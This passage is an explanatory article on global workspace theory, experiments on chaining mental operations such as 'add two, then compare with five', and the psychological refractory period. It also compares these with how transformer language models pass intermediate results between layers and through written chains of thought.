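# Chaining mental steps through a global workspace, and whether step-by-step reasoning in language models works the same way

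## The question and the ideas it needs

Global workspace theory is a cognitive science theory of how the brain's specialized systems share information. Most of these systems work quickly, in parallel and outside awareness. According to the theory, they also share one channel, the global workspace, which holds very little at a time and makes whatever it holds available to all of them. Researchers have mostly used the theory to explain consciousness, but it also offers an explanation of how a person carries out a task with several steps.

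The psychologists Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene gave volunteers the instruction "add two, then compare with five". Someone who sees a 4 has to recognize the digit, add two, and judge whether 6 is larger or smaller than five. The 6 is an intermediate result, meaning that one step produces it and a later step needs it. It never appears on the screen. Chaining means running operations in order, with each using the result of the one before. Nobody is born with a circuit for this particular chain, but people can follow the instruction soon after hearing it.

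Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also do tasks that take several steps. A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. It may also give the answer at once, with no visible working. The question is whether results pass from one step to the next as they do in a brain. Correct answers alone can't settle this, because a system can sometimes produce them without the intermediate steps. In the add-and-compare task, if the only digits shown are 2, 4, 6 and 8, a system could get every answer right from a table with four entries ("smaller" for 2, "larger" for the rest) without computing a sum. Answering the question requires tracing where an intermediate result goes, which part of the system receives it, and what that part does with it.

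### A common channel for specialized processors

The theory's founding text is *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), by the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021), the theory started from the problem of how conscious thought can be serial and hold very little when the nervous system that produces it is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has an enormous capacity. Baars found a model for this in artificial intelligence, where groups under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built programs with a similar layout. In those programs, a "global workspace" was a short-lived region of memory through which many specialized programs could work together on one problem.

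Baars described the brain's global workspace as an "information exchange" between unconscious specialists and compared it to a classroom blackboard and a television station (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes*, 2009). The blackboard comparison suggests that everyone can read the workspace and that it soon fills up. The television station suggests broadcast, which means making one content available to many processors at once. A processor here is a specialized system that performs one kind of operation, such as recognizing a digit or comparing two numbers.

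A global workspace broadcasts each result to every processor, even though only one or two will use it. Baars and colleagues compare this to a fire alarm, which goes out to everybody because no one can know beforehand exactly who will need to respond, and which each listener interprets according to local conditions. The same reasoning applies to a novel task. If the brain had a direct connection from adding to comparing, it would not need to broadcast the sum. Without that connection, a broadcast can still get the sum to the right processor. The drawback is that the channel carries little. In Baars's model, as Dehaene (2026) summarized it in a lecture, a single coalition of processors supplies the content at any one moment.

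### The neuronal version

Baars's original theory was psychological and made no claims about the cortex. Dehaene, with the neuroscientists Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache, turned it into a hypothesis about circuits, the global neuronal workspace. In an early statement of the hypothesis, *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) begin by observing that mental effort does not track the difficulty of the computation. Seeing and moving feel effortless even though they require complex computation, whereas 37 − 9 is trivial to compute but demands attention. They propose that a task takes effort when the existing specialized processors are not sufficient for it.

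The global workspace model divides the brain into two "computational spaces". One is a network of processors with mostly local connections, each of which receives only information relevant to its job. The other is a population of neurons with long axons that link distant areas of cortex in both directions. These workspace neurons are scattered through the cortex rather than forming a separate organ, and they are denser in parts of the prefrontal and parietal lobes. They connect five broad types of processor, for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

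Signals also run downward from the workspace to the processors, amplifying the output of some and suppressing that of others. Dehaene and colleagues call this gating, and it determines which inputs enter the workspace. The long-range connections allow only one pattern of workspace activity at a time. Once established, a pattern can outlast the stimulus that caused it and resist changes in the processors below. This persistence matters for chaining because a sum has to last at least until the comparison begins.

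In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) proposed that several operations in a row can run unconsciously only if the brain already has suitably connected modules for each of them. These connections may come from evolution, development or practice, which is why driving a car stops demanding attention after enough hours at the wheel. Without them, the modules have to exchange contents through the workspace, which serves as a common "communication protocol".

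Their evidence included an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz on a variant of the Stroop task, in which a word interferes with naming a color. People classified a string of characters as red or green just after the word RED or GREEN had appeared. Normally a mismatch between word and color slows the response. When 75 percent of trials were mismatches, however, people learned to expect the opposite color and responded faster on mismatches. They did this only when they consciously saw the word. When the word was masked and they did not report seeing it, mismatches slowed them as usual. The unseen word still affected their responses, but they could not use it to predict the opposite color. Dehaene and Naccache presented the general rule tentatively and described this part of their argument as more speculative than the rest. The experiment also involves only one inference ("the word is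 RED, so expect green"), whereas a chain of arithmetic requires several.

Researchers, including workspace theorists, still disagree about the workspace's anatomy. Baars and colleagues deny that the theory depends on the prefrontal cortex or any other single region. A language model has no cortex, so a comparison with one can leave that dispute aside and has to rest on the theory's functional claims about what shares information with what, and in which order.

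### Access and experience

"Conscious" has two meanings that are easily confused. The philosopher Ned Block uses "access consciousness" for information that is available for reasoning, controlling action and report. "Phenomenal consciousness" is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. These are different concepts, though the two seem to occur together in ordinary life, and whether one can occur without the other is an open question. Block has argued that people may experience more than they can access. For example, someone may experience a scene in rich detail but be able to report only the part they attend to.

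Workspace theory is primarily a theory of access, but some of its defenders go further. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that entry into the workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less", and that the supposedly separate problem of felt experience will fade as the functional account fills in. Many philosophers reject that view. We do not have to take a side to ask whether a system chains its steps through a shared channel, and the answer would not settle the question of experience.

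### Turing's calculating person

The idea that thought proceeds one elementary step at a time is older than workspace theory. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing set out to define what it means to compute a number, starting from how a person does it on paper. His idealized machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. Only one square is in the machine at a time, and Turing wrote that its symbol is the only one of which the machine is "directly aware". That symbol and the current condition together determine whether the machine next writes or deletes a symbol, moves the tape, or changes to another condition. Turing contended that these simple operations include all those a person uses to compute a number.

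In his lecture slides *Putting neurons in culture*, Dehaene reads this as a psychological hypothesis. In this hypothesis, mental objects are discrete symbols, and only one is in awareness at a time. A small set of elementary operations runs without awareness, and everything else a person does mentally comes from consciously executing a series of those operations.

Dehaene acknowledges that a step-by-step machine is not an accurate description of the whole brain. Recognizing a face involves graded activity in very many neurons at once, and early computer algorithms that worked step by step were poor at it. Even comparing two numbers does not look like a digital procedure, because people take longer to decide whether a number is larger than 65 the closer it is to 65. Yet the time people need for a complex calculation is close to the sum of the times for its elementary operations, as one would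 expect of a slow serial machine. Dehaene proposes that both descriptions hold at different levels. Parallel processors carry out the elementary operations, and the workspace calls on them one after another and carries each result forward. He named this arrangement the "human Turing machine", and his slides end with a list of unanswered questions about it, including "How do we 'pipe' the result of one operation into another?"

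### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass, and generating a page of text takes hundreds of them.

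Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every position in the sequence has a vector, a long list of numbers, which at first represents little more than the token at that position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

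Feedforward layers alternate with attention layers. A feedforward layer works on each position separately, while an attention layer moves information between positions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The model derives three new vectors from each position's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the keys of the others to get a weight for each, then adds up their values in proportion to those weights. In "The capital of France is", the last position might give a large weight to "France" and so take in information about that country. Models that generate text restrict this to the same position and earlier ones, since later tokens do not exist yet. This kind of attention is only loosely connected to attention in psychology. It weights many inputs at once and by degrees, whereas a content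 enters the neuronal workspace either fully or not at all.

Chaining within a forward pass is constrained because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 10 cannot use what layer 30 produced. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass, meaning the length of the longest sequence of operations that must happen one after another. The limit still applies at the next position, because attention at layer 10 uses only what earlier positions held at that same layer. A result that first appears at layer 30 can affect the lower layers at later positions only through the chosen token, which is fed back in at the first layer.

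The text a model writes is therefore also input to its later passes. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and every later pass can process them from the first layer up. Once "340" and "68" are in the text, a later pass only has to add them. Writing out steps is closer to Turing's person with pencil and paper than to Dehaene's machine in the head, though attention can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, while Turing's machine scans one square at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

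In their 2026 commentary on research by the AI company Anthropic into its model Claude, Dehaene and Naccache count the lack of loops within a pass as a key difference from the brain, where recurrent circuits sustain the content of the workspace. But they note that successive layers perform serial computations, so depth in the stack could stand in for time, and that a model that keeps producing tokens does form a loop, since its output becomes its input. Chaining in a language model could therefore happen silently, from layer to layer, or in writing, from pass to pass.

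### From an indicator property to five conditions

Comparing a brain with a transformer requires a description of the workspace that does not mention neurons. Butlin and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, supplied one in 2023. They drew fourteen "indicator properties" from leading theories of consciousness. These are features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness if the theories are right. Four come from workspace theory, in order of increasing strength. The first is a set of specialized modules that can operate in parallel. The second is a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck and a mechanism that selects what enters. The third is global broadcast, which makes the workspace's content available to all modules, including those that handle input.

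The fourth concerns chaining. It requires "state-dependent attention", which lets a system handle complex tasks by having its workspace "query modules in succession". Attention is state-dependent when what the system selects next depends on its present state as well as on new input. Butlin and colleagues illustrate successive querying with someone planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, recalls earlier meals, imagines how a dish will taste and how the guests will get on, and evaluates the options. Throughout, the workspace would hold the goal, perhaps with compressed summaries of interim conclusions, and would pass queries and responses between modules.

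They judged that transformers had only a weak claim to any of the four, mainly because nothing in a pass flows back to the component it came from. Their argument concerned the layers of a single pass, however, and an overall judgment does not show which part of the fourth property is missing. It helps to take the property apart:

1. The system has distinct processors, each of which performs its own kind of operation.
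2. It has a shared store of limited capacity, which many processors can read and which holds less than they produce between them.
3. The next query depends on what the store now contains.
4. The receiver computes with what it gets.
5. The cycle can repeat for as many steps as the task needs.

This five-part list is this reference's own reading of the property, and parts of it are stricter than Butlin and colleagues' criteria. The first two conditions restate their first two indicators almost unchanged, and the third is their state-dependence. The best test of state-dependence is a branching instruction, such as "add two; if the result is above five, halve it, otherwise double it", because a fixed sequence of operations would not change with the sum.

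The fourth condition for chaining is recombination, in which the receiving module computes a new answer from the message and its own knowledge. Given 6, for example, the comparison system has to apply what it knows about five. This condition is stricter than broadcast, which requires only that a content be available to other modules. With broadcast alone, a module could relay to the output an answer that another module had already worked out. An experimenter can test for recombination by replacing the intermediate result, in this case the 6, with a 3. If the response is still "larger", the comparison was not using the store.

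The fifth condition specifies what "in succession" means. Butlin and colleagues discuss the Perceiver architecture, which feeds inputs one after another into a small shared workspace. They note that the number of layers that take in input limits how many inputs it can process in sequence. A person working through a long sum is limited by patience and memory, but not by a fixed number of steps.

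## Add two, then compare with five: chained arithmetic in people

"Add two, then compare with five" is about as short as a chain can be, with two operations and one number passed between them. Sackur and Dehaene studied it in four experiments, reported in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). Participants either added two to a digit or subtracted two from it, then compared the result with five. A machine built to Turing's design would finish the arithmetic before starting the comparison, but people do not quite do this.

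### Digits that change sides

Most digits don't show whether a person compared the original digit or the sum with five. If the task is "add two" and the digit is 8, the sum is 10. Both numbers are above five, so "larger" is the right answer even if the person skips the addition. If the digit is 4, the sum is 6, and a person who compares the digit instead of the sum will answer "smaller" instead of "larger". Psychologists call a trial like the second one an incongruent trial, or a conflict trial.

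Sackur and Dehaene used the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 in their experiment on unseen digits. Each instruction turns one of these into a conflict trial:

| Digit shown | Add two | Correct answer | Subtract two | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | smaller | 0 | smaller |
| 4 | 6 | larger (conflict) | 2 | smaller |
| 6 | 8 | larger | 4 | smaller (conflict) |
| 8 | 10 | larger | 6 | larger |

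If these digits appear equally often, someone who skips the addition and compares each digit with five will be right three times out of four, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether people did the addition.

People may respond slowly to the digit 4 because its sum, 6, is only one away from five, and close comparisons are slow. Slow responses to 4 therefore don't by themselves show a conflict. The digit 2 controls for this, since its sum, 4, is also one away from five but is on the same side of five as the digit itself. If people are slower on the digit 4 than on the digit 2, the distance between the sum and five can't be the reason.

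The same pair of digits helps to rule out a shortcut. A person could skip the addition and compare the original digit with three, which always gives the same answer. But 2 and 4 are equally far from three, so this shortcut would not make 4 especially hard.

### The comparison starts early

Sackur and Dehaene first analyzed response times. If the operations run strictly in sequence, the comparison receives only the sum, so it should not matter which side of five the original digit is on. If people take longer on conflict trials, even after accounting for the sum's distance from five, this suggests that the original digit has reached the comparison by some other path.

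They also used the cued-response method, in which people must answer when a signal comes, even if they haven't finished, and the delay before the signal varies. People have to guess when the signal comes very early and can finish when it comes late. At intermediate delays, their answers reflect a partly complete computation. Suppose the digit is 4 and the instruction is "add two". If the steps run strictly in sequence, people interrupted before they finish adding have nothing to compare and can only guess, so accuracy should start at 50 percent and rise. If the comparison starts on the digit itself, people interrupted at the right moment should answer "smaller" more often than the correct "larger", and accuracy should dip below 50 percent before it rises.

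The third method was priming, in which another digit appears just before the target and speeds up or slows down the response to it. Dehaene and colleagues had already used priming with plain comparison in 1998. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* reports that people in that experiment judged whether a visible number was above or below five faster and more accurately when a hidden number before it fell on the same side. Dehaene's *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, a summary of his 2009 lecture course, reports that a hidden number on the opposite side of five from the visible one produced detectable activity in the part of motor cortex that controls the hand for the wrong answer. In a chained task, priming can show whether the prime itself went through the first step. When the task is to add two and then compare with five, a prime of 4 favors "smaller" if it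 goes straight to the comparison and "larger" if two is added first.

Using these methods, Sackur and Dehaene concluded that the two operations run in approximately the right order, but that the comparison appears to start before the addition is complete. The comparison first uses the number on the screen, and only later the sum. Someone who sees a 4 therefore begins to prepare the answer "smaller" and has to reverse it once the addition gives 6.

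Dehaene models simple choices of this kind as a gradual accumulation of evidence, in which each possible answer gains support until one reaches a threshold. The 4 adds support for "smaller", which the 6 then has to outweigh. In this model, conflict slows the response even when the final answer is correct, and a person who responds too soon gives the wrong answer.

Workspace theory can explain the early start, although the experiments don't rule out other explanations. Broadcast would also deliver the digit to the comparison system, which the instruction has already prepared with a criterion, so the comparison would begin as soon as the digit arrived. Making the system wait for a particular number would take additional control, which people apparently exercise imperfectly. So if a language model's second step began on the wrong input and was later corrected, that alone would not distinguish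 the model from a person.

### How a single addition unfolds

The same early error could also occur if the comparison receives the output of the addition, as it should, but before the addition has finished. This explanation would work if an unfinished "4 + 2" looks like a 4.

A study of pointing suggests that it does. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked thirty right-handed French adults to solve single-digit additions and subtractions by pointing to the answer on a line from 0 to 10. The problem appeared on a tablet for a quarter of a second, after the finger had started moving, so people had to calculate as they pointed. The tablet recorded the finger's position sixty times a second. From this the researchers worked out where the finger would land if it kept going straight, and estimated every 30 milliseconds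 how strongly each number in the problem was affecting its direction.

The finger first moved toward the larger number and then toward the answer. In additions that began with the larger number, that number influenced the finger's path more than the smaller one did, starting at about 420 milliseconds in one block of trials and 450 in the other. When the smaller number came first, as in 2 + 7, people reversed the order. The larger number began to influence the finger's path at 390 milliseconds, and the smaller one 120 milliseconds later.

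How long the correction took depended on the size of the smaller number. In 9 − 8, the finger at first followed the path for 9 − 0, then that for 9 − 1, then 9 − 2, and so on. The paths separated about 60 milliseconds later for each extra unit subtracted. When people added different numbers to five, the delay was about 52 milliseconds per unit. For a fraction of a second, the plus sign itself also drew the finger to the right, and the minus sign drew it to the left.

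Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues conclude that people add by moving along a mental number line, starting from the larger number and advancing by the smaller. If they are right, a person who adds two to 4 passes through a state close to 4 on the way to 6. Comparing this unfinished result with five would at first give "smaller", the same answer as comparing the digit on the screen with five. In the other conflict trial, 6 − 2, both comparisons would give "larger".

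The pointing study involved no comparison task, so this link is a conjecture, and pointing at a line may itself encourage people to calculate along one. But the two explanations imply different architectures. If the comparison uses the digit directly, two processors are working in parallel on the same input. If it uses an unfinished sum, the processors run in the right order, but the first passes on its result too early. Sackur and Dehaene favor the first explanation and write that operations which should be serial are "in fact executed partially in parallel". The pointing data are a reason to keep considering the second.

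The same data also complicate the idea of an elementary operation. Adding two single digits counts as one step in the chain, but it has stages of its own, and people took almost a second to complete the pointing movement. Subtractions took longer than additions (1,040 versus 966 milliseconds in the first block).

### What it costs to pass on a result

A two-step task can take longer than its steps done separately, for two reasons. Two tasks in quick succession interfere with each other even when they are unrelated, an effect known as the psychological refractory period. Passing the result of the first step to the second may add a further delay. Sackur and Dehaene's task always required passing a result, so it could not separate the two delays.

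Two experiments published in 2012 compared independent pairs of speeded tasks with chained pairs, in which the second task required the outcome of the first. In both experiments, chaining slowed people down by more than the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row. It also made their response times more variable. An extra operation that took a different amount of time on each trial would increase both the average and the spread, whereas a fixed delay would increase only the average.

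Some of the delay in a chained task might come from having to look somewhere else for the second step. The researchers checked this on the independent pairs, where the second step did not need the result of the first. Shifting attention to a new location had no significant effect on the second response time in one experiment and added 47 milliseconds in the other. Such shifts are therefore a possible confound whenever the two steps of a chain appear in different parts of the screen.

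A related experiment recorded the brain's magnetic fields while people did chained and independent pairs. Chaining slowed the first response as well as the second, and it increased a sustained signal toward the back of the brain. The slower first response is a little surprising, since the person has not yet had to use the result. Perhaps people are already holding on to the result or preparing it for the next step, though the response times alone can't confirm this.

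### Chaining with digits that people do not see

Sackur and Dehaene's fourth experiment tested whether people can carry out the chain on a subliminal digit, one they do not report seeing. They used backward masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't consciously see the first. Participants had to choose an answer on every trial, even if they felt they were guessing. Chateau-Laurent (2020) describes the method in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*, a thesis on how a neural circuit could perform tasks like this one.

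Dehaene's (2009) lecture slides, *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, describe four tasks. People named a masked digit, did arithmetic on it (such as adding two), compared it with five, or did the arithmetic and then compared the result with five. When they judged the digit invisible, they still performed well above chance at naming, adding, subtracting and comparing. On the chained task, they fell to chance according to the slides, and "practically" to chance according to the written course summary. For this task, the slides' plot of accuracy against response time includes only conflict trials, in which comparing the original digit with five gives the wrong answer.

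This contrast is better evidence than a simple success or failure would have been. Dehaene points out that when people do moderately well on hidden stimuli, a skeptic can say that they consciously saw a few of them. But if people had glimpsed the digit on, say, one trial in five, they could have done the whole chain on those trials, and their accuracy would have risen on the chain as it did on the single operations. It did not, so occasional glimpses are an unlikely explanation for their success on the single operations.

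Workspace theorists need this result because some of their earlier evidence has weakened. Dehaene and Naccache had relied on a Stroop experiment, but by 2009 Dehaene was telling his students that a very similar experiment, by Cheesman and Merikle, was no longer considered conclusive.

The fourth experiment still leaves room for sequential processing without awareness. Even comparing a masked digit with five requires the brain to recognize the digit, relate it to five and move toward one of two responses. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* attributes to Dehaene and colleagues the view that people consciously prepare a "chain of processes" from the instructions and then apply it unconsciously to the hidden number. The chain that fails in the masked add-and-compare task requires an unfamiliar transfer from one operation to another. Under the rule Dehaene and Naccache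 proposed, enough practice should create a direct connection between the two operations, and the chain should then run on unseen digits too. That prediction would make a good test of the theory.

### Is a weak signal enough to explain the failure?

Masking a digit weakens the signal it produces in the brain as well as keeping it out of awareness. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* raises this objection to Sackur and Dehaene's interpretation. An unseen digit may never supply enough evidence for the addition to reach its threshold. The same chain of processors could then be in place for seen and unseen digits, but the unseen ones would never get past the first step.

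But people can add two to an unseen digit when that is all they have to do. This is compatible with the objection if a forced choice can use even weak evidence, while a result must be complete before it passes to the next processor. A faint preference for 6 would then be enough to improve people's guesses about the sum but too weak to start a comparison.

Even without a threshold, losses at each step could hide a working chain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the comparison succeeds for an unseen digit on 20 percent of trials and people guess on the rest. They will be right on 60 percent of trials, since half of their guesses will be correct. If the addition also succeeds on 20 percent of trials, independently of the comparison, both steps will succeed on only 4 percent, and accuracy on the chain will be 52 percent. An experimenter would need roughly 4,900 trials to have an 80 percent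 chance of distinguishing 52 percent from guessing at the usual 5 percent significance level, but only about 200 for 60 percent. So an experiment could easily detect the single operation and miss the chain, even though chaining the steps caused no further loss.

A score at chance on the conflict trials could combine two opposite effects. The comparison may sometimes use the unseen 4 directly, as the other experiments suggest it does with a visible 4, which would push people toward the wrong answer and accuracy below 50 percent. A few successful chains could then cancel out these premature comparisons.

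Time may also matter. Dehaene notes that the effects of subliminal stimuli usually fade within a few hundred milliseconds. By the time a person has added two, too little trace of the digit or the sum may remain to compare with five.

These explanations compete more with the idea that chaining requires consciousness than with the idea that it requires a workspace. In the neuronal version of the theory, entering the workspace amplifies a signal and keeps it going. Dehaene raises the possibility that conscious access may be just the accumulation of evidence to a higher threshold than an ordinary response requires. On that view, "the signal was too weak to pass on" and "the digit never entered the workspace" could describe the same event. The experiment can't show that awareness adds anything beyond a strong and lasting signal. To find out, researchers would have to match signal strength between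 seen and unseen digits, which is hard because people tend to see the digits that produce stronger signals.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as unseen. By a strict criterion, a stimulus is subliminal only if people detect or classify it no better than chance. Sackur and Dehaene's participants named their masked digits better than chance. Dehaene prefers to rely on what people report. He argues that a strict criterion overestimates conscious perception, and that with enough trials performance almost never stays exactly at chance. In another masking experiment, he and Antoine Del Cul estimated each person's visibility threshold separately from their reports and from their accuracy, and the two estimates were almost identical.

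### The claim that people can solve unseen equations

In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported a result that Sackur and Dehaene's 2009 conclusion seemed to rule out. They presented equations such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to people who were not aware of seeing them, then showed a visible number. People responded faster when that number was the answer, here 2, than when it was not. Solving the equation step by step means chaining two operations, subtracting 3 from 9 to get 6 and then subtracting 4. The effect appeared for subtractions but, oddly, not for additions.

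Sklar and colleagues hid the equations by continuous flash suppression, which shows each eye a different image so that one image keeps the other out of awareness. The 2015 commentary *Definitely maybe* explains that masking works reliably but only with very short presentations. Flash suppression allows much longer ones, so the two findings are not strictly contradictory. If masked digits fail to chain because their signal is too weak or too brief, the steps of an equation shown for a second or more might still chain.

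The more pressing question is whether the effect is real. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalyzed the data, and Moors told Retraction Watch that the statistical evidence was "much weaker than we thought" (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017). Ran Hassin, the senior researcher on the original study, replied that his group was following the replication attempts closely.

Another criticism concerns the common practice of testing everyone's awareness after the experiment and keeping only those who score at chance, on the assumption that they were unaware. *Regressive research*, which takes one of Sklar and colleagues' experiments as an example, shows by simulation why this misleads. Each of 200 simulated people has a level of knowledge *S*, which averages 1, with 0 meaning no knowledge. Their task performance is 100*S* plus noise, and their awareness score is 0.3*S* plus noise. Both depend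 on the same *S*, so the simulation contains no unconscious knowledge. Yet the quarter of people with the lowest awareness scores appear unaware and still perform the task above chance.

This happens because the awareness test is noisy, so a low score often reflects bad luck rather than a low *S*. If the test were just a coin toss, half of the participants would "fail" it, and they would do as well on the task as everyone else. The same bias arises when researchers discard individual trials on which people reported seeing something, so it could also have inflated the success of single operations in masking experiments. But it doesn't explain why a chain would fail, because hidden awareness would help people with the chain too.

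Direct replication has not settled the matter. Karpinski and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with 94 participants from a different population, and two versions of their abstract report opposite results. *Unconscious arithmetic processing* reports evidence for unconscious addition but not for subtraction. A catalog of replications, FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, lists the other version, *A direct replication*, as a success and quotes its finding as unconscious subtraction, "albeit the effect is weak". An effect limited to one operation, and small even in the replication that supports it, is poor evidence that people can chain operations on numbers they do not see.

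A separate dispute concerns single additions. Ric and Muller reported in 2012 that people can begin to add numbers without being aware of it, but FORRT's *Unconscious addition* records that Tal and Mudrik (2024) failed to replicate this. The failure does not directly contradict Sackur and Dehaene, whose participants knew they were supposed to add. Ric and Muller made the stronger claim that the decision to add can itself be unconscious. Tal and Mudrik also list other findings of unconscious integration, such as matching objects to scenes, that disappeared in larger studies.

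Integration does not require chaining. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* defines integration as forming a new representation from two or more unconscious ones. A processor that received two hidden numbers at once could meet that definition in a single step by responding to the relation between them, without passing a result to another processor.

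## Why people take one step at a time

In a chain, the second step waits for the first because it needs the result. The psychological refractory period shows that one task can also delay another that doesn't need its result. Suppose someone presses a key with the right hand to say whether a number is above or below 45, and a key with the left hand to say whether a tone is high or low. If the tone comes soon after the number, the response to the tone is delayed. Since the two tasks are independent and use different senses and hands, the delay has to come from the way the brain organizes its work.

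*Delays without Mistakes*, a paper on this effect, compares the method to particle physics, where researchers learn about the inside of a particle by colliding it with something else. In the psychology experiments, one task is the object of study and the other is the probe. By changing when one task starts relative to the other, psychologists can work out which parts of a task run in parallel and which have to run one at a time.

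### A timeline for two tasks

The standard account divides each task into perception, a central decision and a movement. When a person does two tasks at once, perception and movement in one can overlap with any stage of the other, but only one central decision can run at a time. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, estimated that when people compare a two-digit numeral with 45, the decision takes about 550 milliseconds, and perception and movement together take about 180.

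For illustration, let perception take 130 of those 180 milliseconds and movement 50. Let the tone task have the same perception and movement times but a shorter decision, of 340 milliseconds. Without interference it then takes 520 milliseconds, close to the average of 518 that Sigman and Dehaene measured when the tone came about a second after the number. If the tone sounds 100 milliseconds after the number appears, the two tasks unfold like this:

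| Time (ms) | Number task | Tone task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number appears | |
| 100 | perception | tone sounds |
| 130 | decision starts | perception |
| 230 | decision continues | perception ends, waiting starts |
| 680 | decision ends, movement starts | decision starts |
| 730 | key press | decision continues |
| 1,020 | | decision ends, movement starts |
| 1,070 | | key press |

The response to the tone comes 970 milliseconds after the tone, and 450 of those are waiting time.

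If the tone sounds 100 milliseconds later, the decision about it still can't start until 680, so the key press still comes at 1,070, which is now only 870 milliseconds after the tone. Every extra millisecond between the stimuli takes a millisecond off the second response time, until the gap reaches 550 milliseconds. At longer gaps the second decision no longer has to wait, and the response takes 520 milliseconds.

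In general, the wait is (P₁ + C₁) − (gap + P₂), or zero if that is negative. P is perception time, C is decision time, and the subscripts refer to the first and second task. A graph of the second response time against the gap should therefore fall with a slope of −1 and then level off. In real data the corner is rounded because the first decision takes longer on some trials than on others.

### Finding the stage that queues

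A slope of −1 shows that some stage of the second task has to wait, but not which one. Researchers try to identify it by lengthening one stage at a time. If the decision stage is the one that waits, taking 70 milliseconds longer to perceive the second stimulus should not delay the response at a short gap, because the second task would have spent that time waiting anyway. At a long gap, the response should come the full 70 milliseconds later. Extra time in the second decision should delay the response at every gap. A longer movement in the first task should not delay the second task, because the decision stage is already free by then.

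Sigman and Dehaene tested these predictions on 32 people. Half did the number task first and half did the tone task first, with gaps from 0 to 1,025 milliseconds. The researchers made the number task harder by writing the number as a French word instead of digits, choosing a number close to 45, or asking for two taps on the key instead of one. The table shows how many milliseconds each change added.

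| Change to the number task | Number first: number response | Number first: tone response, short gaps | Number second: number response, short gaps | Number second: number response, long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word instead of digits | 74 | 87 | no significant effect | 68 |
| Number close to 45 | 91 | 100 | 86 | 92 |
| Two taps instead of one | 175 | no significant effect | 255 | 215 |

Reading the number as a word instead of digits delayed the tone task when the number came first, but added no delay when the number came second and had to wait, so this effect belongs to perception. The extra tap greatly slowed the number response but left the tone response unchanged, so it belongs to movement. Only closeness to 45 behaved like a change to the serial stage, because it delayed the tone response when the number came first and still slowed the number response when the number came second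 and had to wait. People can turn a written number into a quantity while they are busy with a tone, but they cannot decide at the same time whether the quantity is larger than 45.

The spread of response times supported the same division. In a separate group of ten people who did only the number task, the second tap added 249 milliseconds to the average response time and almost nothing to its standard deviation. Numbers closer to 45 added 41 milliseconds to the average and 19 to the standard deviation. We would expect this pattern if the decision accumulates noisy evidence up to a threshold while the other stages take a nearly fixed time.

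People were slower at whichever task came first, even when the second stimulus came a full second later. The number task took 756 milliseconds when it came first and 678 when it came second, and the tone task took 720 and 518. Sigman and Dehaene's model did not account for this, so they had to add a fixed delay to match the data. They suggested that people might need time to prepare to do two tasks in a given order.

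### Choosing what to do first

If preparation takes time, it should take longer when people do not know which task is coming. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, therefore varied the order of the tasks at random and let 16 participants answer in any order. Participants still answered one task after the other. When the number and tone came at the same time, the two responses fell within 150 milliseconds of each other on only 0.8 percent of trials.

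People also tended to answer the number task first. They were equally likely to answer either task first only when the tone came 103 milliseconds before the number. Writing the number as a word reduced this advantage by 38 milliseconds, whereas using a number close to 45 had no reliable effect. So the competition for the decision stage seems to happen after perception, and a stimulus that gets through perception sooner has a better chance of going first. But using the word slowed responses by 86 milliseconds, more than twice the shift in people's choices, so arrival time alone cannot determine the order.

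Three other findings did not fit a simple queue. The first response was now slower at short gaps. For example, when people heard the tone first and answered it first, they took 1,142 milliseconds at gaps under 300 milliseconds and 964 at longer ones. When the number task came second, closeness to 45 no longer had a reliable effect at short gaps. The time between the two responses also varied less than it would if two variable decisions simply ran one after the other.

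Sigman and Dehaene explained these results by adding two stages to the model. People first decide which task to do, which takes longer when both stimuli are competing. After the first task, they have to disengage from it before they can carry out the second response, so a slightly longer second decision can finish in that time without delaying the response. The revised model fits well, but eight of its ten parameters were adjusted to the data, and Sigman and Dehaene do not claim that it is the only model that would work. They also suspect that the delay from disengaging depends on using both hands.

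The first addition matters more for chaining. In the revised model, choosing a task, choosing the first response and choosing the second response occupy the central stage one after the other. Working out what to do next therefore takes up time in the same stage that the steps themselves need.

### A circuit that routes one task at a time

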